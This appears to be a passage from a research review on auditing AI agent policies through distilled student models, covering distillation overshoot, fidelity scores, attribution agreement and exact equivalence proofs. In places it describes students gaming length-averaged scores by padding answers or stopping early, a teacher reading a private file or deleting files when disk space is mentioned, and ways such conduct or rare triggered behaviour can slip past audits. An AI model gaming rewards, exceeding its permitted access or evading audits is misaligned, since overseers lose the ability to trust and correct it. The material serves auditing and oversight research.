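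The same experiments show that the scoring can create faults. If a wrong solution has 100 tokens with an average score of −1, adding 900 filler tokens that score 0 raises the average to −0.1. Some students learned to pad their answers. Others learned to write a short, safe opening and stop before the difficult part, where their scores would have dropped. Both habits come from averaging scores over the answer's length, so neither is evidence that the teacher has the same habit.

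### Students that overshoot their teachers

A student can also become better than its teacher during training and then get worse again. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) call this distillation overshoot in *Beyond the Teacher*. They used a larger Gemma model as the teacher to train a small Gemma model to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based environment.

| | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 68.9% |
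| Student before training | 16.5% |
| Student at its peak | 82.8% |
| Student at the end of training | 73.7% |

They saw a similar rise and fall in 9 of 11 runs, which covered several versions of on-policy distillation.

Their explanation is that training improves the student's weak decisions faster than it worsens its strong ones. Suppose a task requires two correct decisions and the teacher gets each right 83% of the time, so it completes 0.83 × 0.83 = 69% of tasks. The student starts at 99% on the first decision and 10% on the second, so it completes about 10%. If training quickly raises the second decision to 83% while the first is still near 99%, the student completes about 82%. As training continues, the student keeps getting closer to the teacher, so the first decision also falls towards 83% and the completion rate falls to the teacher's 69%.

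The researchers found this pattern in individual actions of a Qwen student. They took successful episodes from shortly after the peak and selected the actions to which the teacher gave a much lower probability than the student did. Within five training updates, the student's average probability for these actions dropped from 0.36 to 0.12, while its probability for actions that the teacher supported rose from 0.80 to 0.89. Most of the tasks the student lost were ones the teacher usually failed. The analysis is retrospective, comparing actions from tasks that the student later lost or kept, so it supports the explanation but doesn't prove that the changed actions caused the losses.

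Czarnecki and colleagues saw an early version of overshoot in their grid worlds, where the student's reward rose and then fell once the student had copied the teacher's wrong decisions exactly. They avoided the fall by having the student copy the teacher only in states where the teacher's expected future reward was higher than the student's.

The student at the peak is the best one to deploy, but a later one is probably better evidence for an audit of the teacher, because it has had more time to take on the teacher's choices, including the bad ones. Developers usually want the peak and may use methods that preserve it. Zhong and colleagues' remedy ignores the teacher wherever the student succeeded with an action to which the teacher assigns a lower probability, and stops the probability of such actions from falling too far. With this remedy, the Gemma student finished at 88.9%. *Teacher-Student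 Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) takes a related approach, strengthening the teacher's influence only at turns where the teacher's action improves the student's final result.

Such methods can hide misconduct that is unrelated to success. If the teacher reads a private file while completing a task, but the student completes the task without reading the file, Zhong and colleagues' remedy preserves the student's behaviour, so the student never learns the teacher's habit.

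Adding the task's reward to training has a similar effect. Spigler damaged Atari teachers by adding random noise to their parameters, which cut their scores to 34% of the original. Students that learned only from these teachers, while choosing their own moves, reached 46% of the original teachers' scores. Students that also learned from the game's reward reached 64%, and so copied the damaged teachers less closely.

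### What access each method needs

| Method | What the teacher must provide | What else the experimenter needs |
|---|---|---|
| DAgger | its action in each state the student reaches | an environment in which to run the student |
| Targeted queries | its action in a small number of selected states | separate features and an environment |
| Random starting states | new recordings from chosen starts | control of the starting state and a record of its parts |
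| Noise around recorded states | its action in many altered states | a way to alter the state directly |
| On-policy distillation | its probabilities for text the student wrote | an environment and, usually, models with the same tokens |

An outsider with only a log of the teacher's actions can't use any of these methods. Ordinary access to a closed language model is enough to query it on constructed states, and to run DAgger if the provider allows enough queries. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, which a provider may not disclose. Pfrommer and colleagues' method requires no queries in the usual sense, but someone still has to run the teacher from the chosen starting states, so old recordings aren't enough.

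### When the teacher answers an unnatural state differently

Anyone who queries the teacher assumes that its answer reflects the policy it follows in ordinary use. This assumption is doubtful in states unlike any the teacher has encountered, and on-policy distillation provides some evidence for that doubt.

In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how unlikely the student's words were under the teacher's model. This mismatch grew with each turn of an episode, and further training barely reduced it. They conclude that the student's small mistakes lead to situations unfamiliar to the teacher, where its guidance is least reliable. Their remedy resembles Ross and colleagues' mixing. The teacher takes every turn at first, and its share falls gradually to zero over the first 80% of training. Across three sizes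 of student, this raised the success rate by an average of 25.5% relative to ordinary on-policy distillation.

High surprise alone doesn't prove that the teacher's guidance is unreliable, since a good teacher should also assign low probability to bad moves. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) reports that, in simulated customer-service tasks, the teacher's support for the student's words fell at the student's first wrong action and did not simply follow the number of turns. This fits the idea that one error leads into unfamiliar situations, but it doesn't show that the teacher's advice there was wrong.

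*State-OPD* (2026) reports that the student's earlier reasoning distorts the teacher's guidance when it stays in the history. The measured gap between the two models shrank over an episode when that reasoning was included, but the same responses showed no such decline once the researchers removed it. A teacher that reads the student's reasoning may therefore start to agree with it, and an auditor who queried the teacher with such a history would overestimate how much the two models agree.

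In a constructed Pong state, the ball and the opponent's paddle may be far apart in a way that never happens in play. If the teacher moves towards the opponent's height there, it may be following the paddle, or its network may be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar screen. The auditor can check by moving the opponent's paddle through its whole range while keeping everything else fixed. A teacher that follows the paddle should switch from "down" to "up" as the opponent's paddle rises past its own, whereas an unpredictable response would have no particular tendency to switch there. Changing something irrelevant by a similar amount, such as the score display, shows how much the teacher reacts to unfamiliar screens in general. Where possible, the auditor should also use conflicts that occur naturally, such as those just after a bounce, even though they take longer to find.

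Unnatural states can also make a faulty teacher look safe. A teacher that deletes files when an instruction mentions disk space might not do so when continuing a history the student wrote, because the style or the earlier steps differ from the teacher's own. An auditor can reduce this risk by letting the teacher carry out the first part of the task, then running the next step twice, once with the mention of disk space and once without.

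## Measuring whether a stand-in agrees with its target, and why

An auditor who can run two models on the same inputs can measure how well one stands in for the other. The usual fidelity score for policies is the share of states in which both choose the same action. For a chosen set S of states:

fidelity = (number of states in S where both policies choose the same action) / (number of states in S)

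If S is a set of held-out recordings, the agreement score is one minus the held-out error. But S can contain any states, and the score depends heavily on which ones. A Pong student that follows the opponent's paddle agrees with a ball-following teacher in 98% of recorded states, but in none of the states where the two rules conflict.

### What the usual score leaves out

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used this score in *ReShap* to compare readable students of game-playing agents. They recorded each agent's states and actions over 1,000 episodes and fitted several students to the recordings, including a decision tree and a logistic regression. The logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum.

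One of the teachers, which played Ms. Pac-Man, chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. A student that always outputs this action has perfect fidelity without using any feature, and Qian and colleagues point out that such a match is uninformative. A constant student also scores well when the teacher strongly favours one action without always choosing it. A fidelity of 92% is impressive if the teacher's most common action accounts for 30% of the states, but not if it accounts for 90%, so an auditor should also report the constant student's score.

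Fidelity can also rank students differently from reward. In LunarLander, the agent has to land a simulated spacecraft softly between two flags. For one teacher, the results were:

| Student | States with the same action as the teacher | Reward, as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The score counts every state equally, although a few mistakes near the ground can decide whether the craft lands or crashes. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) found the same mismatch between fidelity and performance in Atari games. One student with a fidelity of 82.9% played badly, while another with 54.7% outperformed its teacher.

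Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing an agent to deploy, but not for studying the teacher.

Comparing the policies' rules instead of their actions can mislead even more. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, divided the states of CartPole into 256 cells and recorded the action that each of two independently trained agents usually took in each cell. The two lists of rules had an overlap of 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they gave the same action in all 77 cells that both covered. Yet on 10,000 fresh states the agents chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, about what a constant guess would achieve, possibly because the cells are so coarse that two agents can share a rule for a cell and still act differently in most states within it. The result concerns only one pair of agents, but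 it is a reason not to treat similar-looking decision trees as evidence of similar behaviour.

### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

In June 2026, Chlenski and colleagues at Meta used interventions to compare the reasons behind the answers of eleven language models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. They used 3,270 prompts from BoolQ, a benchmark that pairs a short passage with a true-or-false question about it. For each prompt they recorded the model's log-odds:

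log-odds = log(probability of "true") − log(probability of "false")

They then removed one sentence at a time, including sentences of the instructions, and recorded how much the log-odds changed. This change is the sentence's attribution. In an invented example, two models give almost the same answer for different reasons:

| Input | Model A's log-odds | Model A's attribution | Model B's log-odds | Model B's attribution |
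|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole passage | 2.0 | – | 2.1 | – |
| without sentence 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| without sentence 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Both models give "true" a probability of nearly 0.9, but model A depends on sentence 1 and model B on sentence 2.

Prediction fidelity is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds across all prompts. Attribution fidelity is the squared correlation between their attributions across all removals. A value of 0 means the two sets of numbers have no linear relationship, and 1 means they have a perfect one. A model that always gave the opposite answer with equal confidence would also score 1, so an auditor should check how often the two models' answers match.

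Across the 55 pairs of models, the median prediction fidelity was 0.718 and the median attribution fidelity was 0.451. The closest pair, Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, scored 0.956 and 0.826. Shuffling the attributions gave an attribution fidelity of 0.175, while repeated measurements suggested that noise alone would still allow at least 0.913. The typical pair therefore agreed on reasons more than expected by chance, but much less than noise alone would allow.

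The gap between the two medians is harder to interpret, because it depends on which prompts the comparison includes:

| Prompts | Median prediction fidelity | Median attribution fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| correct answer is "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| correct answer is "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| correct answer is "true" and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| correct answer is "false" and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

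Two competent models tend to have positive log-odds when the answer is "true" and negative log-odds when it is "false". This alone produces a high correlation across all prompts, even if their confidence varies in unrelated ways within each group. Attributions largely avoid the problem because each one compares a model with itself on the same question. In the last two rows, keeping only the prompts that both models answer correctly also narrows the range of log-odds, which can lower the correlation.

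High prediction fidelity may therefore mean little more than that both models are good at the task. Likewise, a student and teacher may agree simply because both play Pong well. But the disagreement about reasons does not depend on the gap, because attribution fidelity stayed below 0.6 in every row.

### Similar internals, different effects

Attention weights indicate how much a language model draws on each part of its input, and people often treat them as an explanation of its answer. Chlenski and colleagues measured them in the five models whose internals they could inspect. These models distributed their attention over the sentences in very similar ways, with a median squared correlation of 0.904. But attention in one model hardly predicted how much removing a sentence would change another model's answer, with a median of 0.002.

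A breakdown of the attributions helps explain how models can look alike inside and still respond differently. Just before answering, a model has computed a list of numbers, z. Its log-odds measure how far z extends along a fixed direction, v, that separates "true" from "false". If removing a sentence changes z by Δz, then:

attribution = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × (cosine of the angle between Δz and v)

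The models largely agreed on which removals caused a big internal change (0.843), but they agreed much less on how that change aligned with the direction that determines the answer (0.201). An auditor who compared only attention, or only the size of internal changes, would greatly overestimate how far one model's reasons apply to another.

Removing sentences gives better evidence and requires less access. It takes one query for the full prompt and one for each sentence, or about 31,000 queries per model in this study. However, the provider has to reveal the probabilities of the most likely tokens. Chlenski and colleagues left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because their providers do not reveal any. An auditor who can see only the actions can still count how often removing a sentence changes the action, but will miss changes in probability that are too small to change the action.

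A stand-in can also be more reliable on some inputs than others. The researchers used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence most strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for a method that counted shared words. On the other prompts it was right 47% of the time. Selecting prompts on which Qwen was confident did not help, so its confidence was a poor guide to whether its reasons matched GPT-4o's.

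These eleven models were not distilled from one another, so the results are only indirect evidence about students. Training on a teacher's outputs may bring both a student's answers and its reasons closer to the teacher's. But it doesn't guarantee this, since Wu and colleagues' students learned an easier cue even when they trained on the teacher's probabilities. Each BoolQ question also requires only a single answer, so the dataset does not test what happens when an agent's actions affect its next observation.

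The same test would work on a student and its teacher. In Pong, the auditor could hide the opponent in a set of recorded states and compare how much each model's probability of moving up changes.

### Teachers that disagree with themselves

A teacher that samples its actions will sometimes act differently in the same state, which limits how closely any student can match its log. Suppose a teacher chooses between two actions in every state and gives the more likely one a probability of 0.8. A student that always chooses the more likely action will match 80% of the recorded actions on average, and no student can do better. A student that copies the teacher's probabilities exactly and samples from them will get a lower fidelity score, because it will match only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% on average.

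If the teacher were run again, its decisions would also match 68% of those in its own log. Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this figure the re-sampling level in *Staged Semantic Distillation*. In November 2026 they measured it for language-model agents that trade in a simulated stock market. Each agent writes an analysis of the day's news and prices, then decides whether to buy or sell. The student is a small network that writes no text. It represents each analysis as a list of numbers and always makes the same decision for the same input.

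The researchers reran the teacher about 20 times in each of 1,998 situations from the first trading round of the day. They did one set of runs with the recorded analysis and another with a new analysis for every run. The scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of recorded purchases matched and the share of recorded sales matched.

| | With the recorded analysis | With a new analysis |
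|---|---|---|
| Teacher run again (re-sampling level) | 93.7% | 78.6% |
| Student | 91.0% | 72.5% |
| Student's score as a share of the re-sampling level | 97.1% | 92.3% |
| Constant student's score as a share of the re-sampling level | 53.4% | 63.6% |
| Always choosing the teacher's most frequent action (estimate) | 94.8% | 83.0% |

The student matches the teacher's logged actions 72.5% of the time. The teacher, when re-sampled, matches them only 78.6% of the time, so the student reaches 92.3% of the teacher's own agreement rate. That percentage makes the copy look better than it is, because a student that always chose the teacher's most frequent action would score higher than the re-sampled teacher. The actual student reaches 87.4% of that higher score. In new analyses, the student's more likely action differed from the teacher's in 23% of situations, though the teacher may have been almost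 evenly split in some of them.

An auditor who has the teacher's probabilities, or can estimate them from repeated runs, can compare them with the student's to avoid penalising a faithful copy for the teacher's randomness. Niu and colleagues also made this comparison and found that the student's probabilities were closer to the teacher's when the student had the recorded analysis.

The experiment also suggests that the student uses the analysis as a cue. When the researchers gave the student an analysis from an agent that had made the opposite decision, the student changed its own decision in 64.7% of cases, compared with 12.8% when the analysis came from an agent that had made the same decision. The teacher's decisions became much more consistent when its analysis stayed fixed, which suggests that it relies on the analysis too. These results don't show which statements in the analysis affect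 either model's decisions.

Measuring the re-sampling level took about 120,000 calls to the teacher. The provider could have changed the model between the original recording and these later runs. Niu and colleagues repeated 128 situations four days after the later runs, and the levels moved by less than half a percentage point. They did not repeat the teacher's decisions in later trading rounds, where the student's earlier actions affect its inputs, so the student's closed-loop behaviour has no comparable reference.

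### Proving agreement on every input

An agreement score from a sample of states can miss rare disagreements, such as those that appear only when a trigger is present. If a student and a deterministic teacher agree in all of 1,000 independently chosen states, an auditor can be 95% confident only that they disagree in fewer than about 0.3% of states chosen the same way.

For some models, software can prove that two versions give the same output for every possible input. If the proof covers everything an agent does, the copy meets de Haan and colleagues' condition for having no dropped or added cues. The two versions will also behave identically in closed loop, apart from differences caused by randomness in the environment.

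Such proofs are feasible for moderately sized tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. Like a single tree, an ensemble has a limited number of regions, so a search can cover every case. Vidal and Ferry describe a method by Emine and colleagues that makes an ensemble smaller without changing its predictions:

1. Find a smaller, reweighted set of the trees that matches the original on a list of inputs.
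2. Search all possible inputs for one where the two versions disagree.
3. Add that input to the list and repeat until the search proves that no disagreement exists.

A related method, called born-again trees, replaces a whole ensemble with a single decision tree that makes the same predictions.

Exact simplification is also possible for small neural networks made of ReLU units, which output zero whenever their input is negative. Serra and colleagues used optimisation software to find units that stay on, or stay off, for every input. A unit that is always off only outputs zero, so removing it leaves the network's output unchanged. Vidal and Ferry note that modern deep networks are too large to simplify directly with such exact methods, so the methods can't be used directly on current language-model agents.

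These methods need full access to the original model, so they can't be used on a closed teacher. Emine and colleagues' guarantee also covers only the predicted class or, for an agent, the chosen action. Two ensembles can have the same most likely action for every input and still give it different probabilities, so agents that sample from those probabilities may behave differently.

Some newer methods make ensembles even smaller by guaranteeing identical predictions for only some inputs. Yajima and Matsui cover only inputs that resemble the available data, and Akkerman and colleagues also exclude inputs for which the original ensemble's predictions are uncertain. This may be acceptable for ordinary use, but the guarantee may not apply in an audit that hides Pong's opponent or moves CoinRun's coin.
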